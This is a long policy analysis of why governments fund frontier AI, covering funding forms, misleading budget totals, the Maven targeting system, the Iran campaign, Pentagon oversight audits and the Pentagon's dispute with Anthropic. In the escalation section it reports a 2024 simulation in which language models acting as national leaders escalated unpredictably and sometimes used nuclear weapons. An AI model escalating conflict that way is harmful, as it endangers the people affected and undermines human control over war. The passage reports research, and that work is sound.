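# Why governments fund frontier AI: security, economic competition and the expectation of transformative returns

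## What governments fund and how their reasons can be tested

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) by funding university research, buying software for ministries and armed forces, building computing centres, lending to companies and taking shares in them. They publicly give four main reasons for spending on the most advanced systems: military advantage, cybersecurity, intelligence and economic competition. A rival explanation is that they spend more because they believe AI will soon transform wealth and power, leaving states without it worse off, than because of results so far. The two explanations may both be partly true. They are hard to tell apart, partly because "AI" covers very different purchases and published spending totals include different things.

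### Frontier AI, transformative AI and AGI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the computing power to train and run them. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, separates the race to develop the most cutting-edge AI from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. A good deal of public money goes to spreading and using AI. In China, according to Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), state funding favours applied industrial automation over cutting-edge research.

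Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects, as AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Bego left AGI out of her analysis, partly because definitions vary and experts do not agree on what achieving it would entail. A system that automated only scientific research might transform an economy without being AGI, and an AGI might take years to change much if firms and armies were slow to adopt it. When a minister promises "leadership in AI", it is often unclear which of the two the minister means, although the case for spending on each is quite different.

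### The forms state money takes

Research grants are the largest form of government AI funding in the American data up to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts $5.05 billion in federal AI grants for 2024. About 42% came from the Department of Health and Human Services and 38% from the National Science Foundation. The median grant over 2013–24 was $304,000, enough to support a research group for a while but not to train a frontier model.

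Governments also buy access to models that companies have already built. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would help the Pentagon develop AI workflows for national security missions. Such access can end abruptly. According to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, effectively ending its federal work. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2026 that some agencies had sought out AI through new contracts, while in other cases companies had brought products to agencies that had no specific requirement for AI.

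A third option is for the state to provide the computing capacity itself, alone or with private partners. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts 44 public or public-private AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, largely because of a joint European supercomputing programme. China had 85. These figures count machines regardless of their size. Public capacity is not always publicly funded. The United States runs a pilot called the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and development tools. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) found that most of what the pilot provides is donated by private firms, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic.

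Loans and subsidies lower a company's costs without making the state its customer or owner. India's national programme, IndiaAI, combines industrial subsidies with educational grants and start-up funds. Sitaraman and Parek attribute this mix to India having fewer established AI firms to buy from. Lending is harder to trace. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts outstanding loans to small and medium-sized Chinese technology firms at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. This lending is mostly a product of a state-dominated banking system, but the figure covers all kinds of technology and does not separate out AI.

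When a state funds a company with equity, it becomes a part-owner. China does this through government guidance funds, which the state sets up both to earn a financial return and to advance its strategic priorities. The newest large fund, which China announced in March 2025, is to invest in AI and other advanced technologies over the coming years, but its headline figure can be misleading.

### Why headline totals mislead

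Stanford HAI lists China's March 2025 fund as a $138 billion state venture fund. China Banking News, citing official sources, says the fund is meant to attract nearly one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) of regional and private capital. By that description, much of the $138 billion is money the central government hopes others will invest. The American counterpart, Stargate, is a joint venture of companies and investors that plans to put between $100 billion and $500 billion into data centres by 2029. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025, which made it look like a national programme.

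Budget labels can also mislead. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included its first separate line for "autonomy and autonomous systems", worth $13.4 billion, as DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported. Only part of this is AI spending, because autonomy money goes largely to drones, which need airframes, motors and radio links as well as software. The software that steers a cheap drone also has little in common with a frontier model. Autonomy and drone spending overlapped in the following year's figures too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) found that most of the $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology would go to a single office for autonomous warfare.

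Funding figures can also refer to different stages of spending. In the United States, the administration first requests money. Congress then authorises programmes in one law and provides the money in another, called an appropriation. An agency obligates the money when it signs a contract or makes an award that legally binds the government to pay, and the cash leaves the Treasury later. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) also distinguishes discretionary money, which comes through the annual appropriations acts, from mandatory money, which comes through other laws. Congress can provide mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority.

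News reports often give the amount requested, because it comes first and is usually a large, round number. A request is good evidence of what an administration wants but poor evidence of what a country spends. Of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare office for fiscal 2027, $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, and Congress had enacted none of the total when the Congressional Research Service updated its tables on 3 September 2026.

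### How much money there is

The most detailed recent count of American federal AI contracts comes from Brookings. Its researchers searched contract descriptions for AI keywords and found 1,743 contracts in a batch that runs from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. Potential value is what a contract would pay if the government took up every option and placed every order that the terms allow, and agencies often spend far less.

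The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of the potential value but only about three quarters of the contracts (1,319). Its contracts therefore averaged nearly $70 million each, while those of other agencies averaged under $3 million. Among civilian agencies, the Department of Commerce had $197 million and NASA $45 million, according to a follow-up by the same team, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

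Federal AI spending rose steeply, but the reported growth rates need more caution. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) reports that obligations rose by 966%, from $675 million in the 2024 batch to $7.2 billion in the 2026 batch. The later batch covers two and a half years, so this is not growth from one budget year to the next. The paper also reports that the potential value of defence contracts rose by 1,605% to $90.7 billion. That implies about $5.3 billion for defence in 2024, which is more than the $4.6 billion the paper gives for the whole government.

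A bigger problem for studying frontier AI funding is that the firms with the largest contract totals (Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC) are not known for developing frontier models. They build data systems, advise agencies and integrate other companies' products. Some of their work surely runs on frontier models, but a keyword search cannot show how much. It can also include contracts in which AI is a small component and miss AI contracts whose descriptions never use the word.

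Other counts of the same government's contracts produce quite different totals. Deltek, a firm that sells data on government markets, reported $5.6 billion in contract obligations for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 in its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*. Stanford HAI's yearly figures add up to about $1.9 billion in contracts for calendar years 2022 to 2024. Both use the same federal procurement database, and the periods differ by only a few months, which cannot explain a threefold gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from the rules for deciding what counts as AI. Stanford's rule is strict because it includes only obligations made after AI-related activity first appears in an award.

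Counting grants matters even more when judging whether the military dominates the AI budget. In the Stanford HAI data for 2024, the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of AI spending through contracts and similar agreements but only about 2% of AI grants, and grants totalled over six times as much. Its share of the combined total was roughly 12%. The 98.9% from Brookings is compatible with this figure because it measures the ceilings of contracts up to March 2026, while the 12% measures money committed in 2024, mostly to researchers. Citing only one of them could make American AI funding look essentially military or essentially scientific.

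On any of these counts, public money is small next to private money. Stanford HAI reports $20.4 billion of US public AI spending over 2013–24 and $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. A fairer comparison uses 2024 for both. Public spending that year was about $5.9 billion. Private investment grew by 160% from 2024 to 2025, which puts the 2024 figure near $110 billion, about nineteen times the public amount. The private figure covers financing rounds such as venture capital but excludes what the large cloud companies spend from their own revenue, which Bego puts at more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The public figure excludes classified programmes, which would narrow the gap but would have to be very large to close it.

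The nearest comparable figure for China is an academic estimate, cited by Stanford HAI, that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages nearly $8 billion a year, compared with Chinese private investment of $12.4 billion in 2025. The estimate depends on which firms the researchers classed as AI companies. It measures equity stakes, which the state may one day sell at a profit, whereas the American figures measure grants and purchases. It also ends before the recent expansion. Bloomberg News' *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a five-year data centre programme worth about 2 trillion yuan, but the report relies on unnamed sources and Beijing was still drafting the plan at the time.

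The European figure is even less reliable. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across European countries for 2013–24. Britain, which has left the EU, accounts for $1.6 billion of this, leaving about $2.1 billion for the other countries, most of which are EU members. The total may be too high, because many of the contracts are framework agreements that record maximum rather than actual spending. But it also omits research grants, for which no systematic European data exist, so it may instead be far too low.

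### What would count as a good reason

A government's stated justification for spending money is the reason it gives in public, while its motive is the reason that actually drives the decision. Outsiders have to infer the motive from documents, testimony and choices. The two reasons often coincide, but when they differ, a government's choices tend to be better evidence of its motive than its speeches. New York State, for example, pays for a computing centre called Empire AI so that university researchers can work without depending on private firms. It put the centre in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Sitaraman and Parek point out that this location also spreads the economic benefits beyond New York City. Research may well be the main purpose of the centre, but it would not have determined the location on its own.

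Some evidence about motive is only suggestive. Witness lists, for example, show whom legislators hear from but not what persuades them. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%.

Demonstrated returns similarly need to be separated from other reported benefits. A demonstrated return is a benefit that someone has measured in use and compared with what would have happened without the AI, such as hours saved, flaws repaired or targets correctly identified. Many official figures measure something else. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports savings from OneGov, a set of government-wide purchasing deals that the US General Services Administration negotiates. These savings are reductions in price, which an agency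 could record even if nobody used the software.

An expected return is a future benefit multiplied by the probability that someone assigns to it, so a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify spending a lot today. Governments reasonably spend on this basis when they buy vaccines for epidemics that may not come. But an expected return is only as reliable as the probability behind it, which officials rarely state. When they present an expected return as a demonstrated one, readers cannot tell how much of the case depends on a forecast.

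Even when a benefit has been demonstrated, evaluators need to ask how much of it would not have happened without the government's money, which economists call additionality. This matters especially in frontier AI because private firms pay for most of the development. Suppose an agency buys access to a model and its analysts work faster. The purchase led to the faster work, but not to the model itself, which the company would have built anyway for its other customers. The agency's money may have added a version that runs on a classified network, or an earlier delivery date.

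The classic argument that public money adds something is based on spillovers, the value a company creates but does not capture. Because of them, companies invest less than would be best for society. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically kept only about 3% of the total social returns from major technologies. Supporters of public AI similarly argue that the state can pay for public goods in which profit-seeking firms would underinvest. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that the American stock market boom is making up for private underinvestment, and that because China has no comparable boom, its state must step in and accept some waste and duplication.

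The argument is stronger for China than for the United States, because where exuberant investors already supply the missing capital, an extra public dollar for the same purpose adds little. Even in China, it is unclear how much of the growth in investment public money caused. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, attributes the recent growth in frontier technology investment mainly to data-centre building by large online companies such as Alibaba. Public money can change who enters a market, but that is not always a gain. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state capital arriving faster than the industry can absorb it, in a sector where roughly 80,000 companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years.

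Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without government funding. Researchers can estimate it by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, or firms that barely qualified for a subsidy with firms that barely missed out. These comparisons work for programmes with many similar recipients. They are of little use for a single contract with one of the few companies at the frontier, and the public cannot use them when the results are secret. In those cases the effect may be unknown, but that does not mean there is none.

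Each official reason for funding frontier AI should be tested with three questions. What exactly does the government claim the money will achieve? What results has anyone measured so far, and against what alternative? Did public money cause those results, or would private firms have produced them anyway?

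## Military advantage

### The official case in Washington and Beijing

The fullest American statement of the military case is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's name. Hegseth argues that AI will redefine warfare within a decade and that armed forces are in a race to adopt it. He lists computing power, models, capital markets and two decades of operational data among American advantages, and concludes that "speed wins". He tells commanders to treat adoption rates and the length of each decision cycle as decisive, and accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

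The strategy rests on seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to help manage battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence, though Hegseth describes it only vaguely. The other two are GenAI.mil, which gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office work.

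Hegseth wants the newest frontier models running across the department within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. He says the military cannot work with models that are "months or years old". He cites no test in which a newer model improved a military result, but he orders his AI office to measure "mission impact" and says later funding will depend mainly on those measurements.

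China's armed forces reached a similar position earlier. The People's Liberation Army divides its modernisation into mechanisation, "informatisation" (linking forces through sensors and networks) and "intelligentisation", in which AI takes over some of the perceiving, deciding and acting. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon. In his October 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its case rests on a theory of how war is changing, whereas Hegseth can cite combat data. Both Chinese texts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their arguments apply equally to spending on drones, sensors and specialised software as to spending on frontier models.

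### How much of the case needs a frontier model

Officials argue that AI speeds up military decisions, lets each person process more targets, makes it possible to field autonomous weapons in large numbers, and cuts the cost of logistics and administration. These claimed benefits depend on frontier models to very different degrees.

The claim about targets began with narrow software. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting, grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, it detects people, vehicles and equipment with convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition software much older than today's language models. Such a network can be very good at finding missile launchers but unable to do anything else.

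Much of the gain in decision speed comes from putting data on one screen, and ordinary software can rank aircraft by distance and fuel. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes what language models add. It cites Maven's former technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. He said that language models can absorb thousands of detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. They also let more people use the system, because users can question Maven in everyday language, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

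The value of this addition is hard to estimate. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from the same agency, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that is right, frontier models matter a great deal, but the official's agency helped build Maven, and the estimate comes with no description of what was timed.

Of the military uses of AI, autonomous weapons need frontier models least. A small drone has to recognise a target and steer towards it using a cheap chip, and it often has no radio link to a model in a data centre. Its targeting software is therefore narrow, though frontier models may help engineers write the drone's code or help planners direct a swarm.

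The Pentagon's clearest use of frontier models is in administration, because the models were built to draft and summarise. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) gives the department's own count of GenAI.mil users, which rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Service members have used generative AI for personnel evaluations and award citations, and the department has used it for reports that Congress requires. The count shows that staff find the tools convenient, but not how much the department saved or whether the additional paperwork was needed.

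The Pentagon has made less progress in using AI for logistics. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that his department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting supply and procurement data. A better language model would not solve that problem if the records are in systems it cannot access.

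### Maven in exercises and in Iran

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS describes how a strike proceeds in the current system. An analyst works from a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The software puts a yellow box around each object it has classified as a possible target, and the analyst checks the label. It then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike and compares them by time, distance and fuel. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Stanley has said that staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, has him putting it at "six, eight,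 ten".)

The best-known evidence of a productivity gain comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Emelia Probasco wrote this outside assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, though outsiders can only study such an exercise with the corps's help.

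Even if the reported result is accurate, the comparison sets an exercise against a war and credits Maven with twenty years of progress in networks, databases and screens. A fair test would give two similar teams the same targets but give the AI to only one. The result is also weak evidence about frontier models. CSIS notes that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024, after the exercises that the assessment covers. Image recognition and well-connected data probably account for nearly all of the gain.

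A second estimate comes from retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the same corps. He said the system allowed staff to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying an investigation by *The Economist*. Scarlet Dragon suggests a hundredth. The two figures may measure different things, since planning a war involves much more than targeting, but the gap is a reason not to quote either as the overall effect of AI on military staff.

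The numbers were much larger in the war against Iran, where the American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official. Palantir, the vendor, has claimed that the number of users doubled every six months for over two years.

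Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports usage figures from a Pentagon spokesperson. During the campaign, classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38%. The peak daily number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425% to roughly 20 billion. Spread over 100,000 users, that would be 200,000 tokens each, close to the article's figure for one heavy user of a paid chatbot. So people were using language models intensively, or had set up agents that were. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of what this activity had produced.

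None of these figures measures what AI added to the campaign. CSIS writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, as calling the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If the American military managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, it is hard to see how Maven multiplied its capacity by ten. The tenfold figure may describe how fast staff prepare targets, while the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and target lists drawn up in peacetime.

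### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most evidence on autonomous weapons, mostly about terminal guidance, a modest function that lets an attack drone reach its target after losing contact with its pilot. Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone keeps the target in view and completes the flight. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

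That would be a very large improvement for a small price. However, the estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and much of the knowledge in this field comes from units and manufacturers with a product to promote. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, a low-tech alternative that cannot be jammed and needs no AI.

Even if the higher hit rates reported from Ukraine are correct, they are weak evidence for funding frontier models, because a developer can train a tracking program on video of vehicles and run it on cheap hardware. The success of such programs supports spending on drones, chips, cameras and battlefield data, but it is not a return on the general-purpose models that the Pentagon wants within 30 days of release.

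### What the auditors examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined military AI several times, but mainly how the Pentagon manages it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by that month.

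Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the same audit, adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and that 29 of its 64 planned lines of work were incomplete in April 2026. The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, a sample too small to generalise from. The Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, which bears directly on frontier models. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

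Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports on a separate GAO audit of the Pentagon's independent testing office, which normally establishes whether new weapons work. GAO found that Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025. Staffing later recovered to 45. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. One of the units it lost was a directorate that covered emerging technologies, among other subjects. GAO found a higher risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case.

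Hegseth has openly defended this trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He argues that delays in delivering a weapon also lead to deaths. This is reasonable when the weapon works, but with fewer testers the department will find it harder to tell whether it does.

Auditors have found similar gaps in what the Pentagon knows about its progress. A GAO report of April 2025, cited by CSIS, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan to connect all American sensors and forces, and had not specified or tracked concrete goals. Maven is now a core part of that plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) adds that officials across the federal government found the costs of AI hard to understand. Neither audit tested whether Maven's users choose better targets than people without it, which is the most important measurement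 for the military case.

### Errors, trust, speed and escalation

The clearest objection to AI targeting is that it may help armies make mistakes faster. On the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates the review's findings, since AI was one of four causes.

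EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site in Minab as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person sees the same outdated image as the software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

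*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, is the only outside attempt here to compare civilian harm before and after AI. It covers an earlier war, examining American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the military keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms. The finding still counts against the claim that AI makes war more precise, because the Pentagon has the records that could support this claim.

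Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died. The survivor said the men were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people mistook for a threat, an error that a more accurate detector would not prevent.

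Military officials reply that war has always produced such errors. Stanley said at a technology conference that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wants the best combination, with software processing data and people supplying context and legal judgement. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The response to overreliance on AI therefore includes using more of it, though this could work well for spotting old satellite images, which is tedious for people and easy for software.

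Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can keep the human half of the team from really checking the machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a 2024 study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with little knowledge of AI were the most prone to trust it too much, while those with none tended to distrust it and those with the most were better calibrated. This gives some support to the military's reliance on training, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of a targeting cell.

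Time pressure may matter more than knowledge. Sandboxx states, without giving a source, that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds per target if only one person reviewed each target and nobody did anything else, though staff need not work at the system's maximum rate. The same ratio of people to targets is presented both as a gain in efficiency and as a loss of scrutiny, but the Pentagon has published figures only on the gain in efficiency.

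A separate objection is that speed does not decide wars. Striking targets quickly is useful if hitting those targets leads to a political result and the ammunition lasts. Stanley raised part of this problem when he asked whether American supply chains could sustain the pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years, and he added that the department had previously underestimated how long wars would last. He proposes extending AI from targeting to logistics. That is sensible, but it implies that targeting, which has the most impressive figures, is not what limits a long war.

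Faster decisions could also make a crisis harder to stop, because each side would have less time to find out whether an alarm is false. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are far behind current ones, and no army is known to let a model decide on war, so the result is a warning about a possible use, not about Maven. Hegseth's implicit answer to all such concerns is that moving slowly is the greater danger, which assumes that rivals will not slow down.

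### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's conflict with one of its suppliers is better evidence of how it values frontier models than its strategy is, because the Pentagon had to give something up in the conflict. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic's model Claude powered Maven's language functions. Defense One (2026) notes that Claude was only one part of a larger system, so accounts of it choosing targets in Iran are misleading.

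In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In CSIS's account, the Pentagon then demanded this wording from Anthropic and wanted to drop the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that it had previously accepted. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

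The military was defending the principle that elected governments and the law should decide how armed forces use a weapon, and that a supplier should not hold a veto in wartime. Anthropic could answer that any seller may refuse a contract, and that a company knows the limits of its product. Current law does not settle every question about new technology, so uses that nobody has yet debated may count as "lawful".

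The courts have split. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the Pentagon's measures. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that her order left the military free to choose another supplier but barred it from punishing the company beyond the disputed contract.

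Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the decision to a broad reading of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk.

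Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

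Without waiting for the ruling, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with eight frontier AI companies to use their tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use". By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A ruling in Anthropic's favour would therefore not by itself restore Claude to that work.

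Replacing the model was difficult because, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and putting a new model on classified networks took a lot of work. The department accepted this disruption in the same months as a war, which suggests that it valued unrestricted use more than any particular model. Its hurry to sign up eight other companies suggests that it did not want to be without frontier models.

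The episode is much weaker evidence of how well the models perform. A buyer with several nearly equal suppliers can drop one without much lasting disruption, whether the product is vital or just convenient. The label also went further than a change of supplier requires, and if Lin is right that the aim was retaliation, part of the Pentagon's conduct reflects anger at a company and not a judgement about military value. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other federal agencies were clamouring for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while the White House gave them no guidance on whether they could use it.

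## Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity case for funding AI depends more directly on frontier models than the military case does. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files or take over a machine. Finding one allows an attacker to exploit it or a defender to fix it. Whoever first gets a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities therefore has an advantage until comparable models spread. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates this delay at four to seven months for models that anyone can download. Governments conclude that defenders, including the state, should get new models first.

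Cybersecurity gives governments a reason to seek early access to frontier models, but only sometimes a reason to fund them. A government that can use a model for a month before its release gets much of the benefit without paying to develop it. It needs to spend money if the companies refuse to cooperate, if it wants tools that nobody sells, or if vulnerabilities would otherwise go unfixed.

### The official case in Washington and London

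President Trump adopted the argument as policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cyber defence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks and spies on foreign ones, uses a classified test of cyber skill to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

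The order commits very little money. Everything in it is subject to available appropriations, and on grants, Trump only asked the budget office to find out whether existing programmes had funds for applicants developing AI vulnerability detection. The order's stated purpose also goes beyond security, since it promises a cybersecurity effort that will enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

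Some evidence suggests the security worry was sincere. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* contrasts the order with the administration's earlier actions, which mostly aimed to reduce regulation. The White House also hesitated, postponing a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). An administration so hostile to AI rules probably would not have asked for what the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls an "early look" at powerful models unless something had alarmed it. But the request was politically easy to make, because the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

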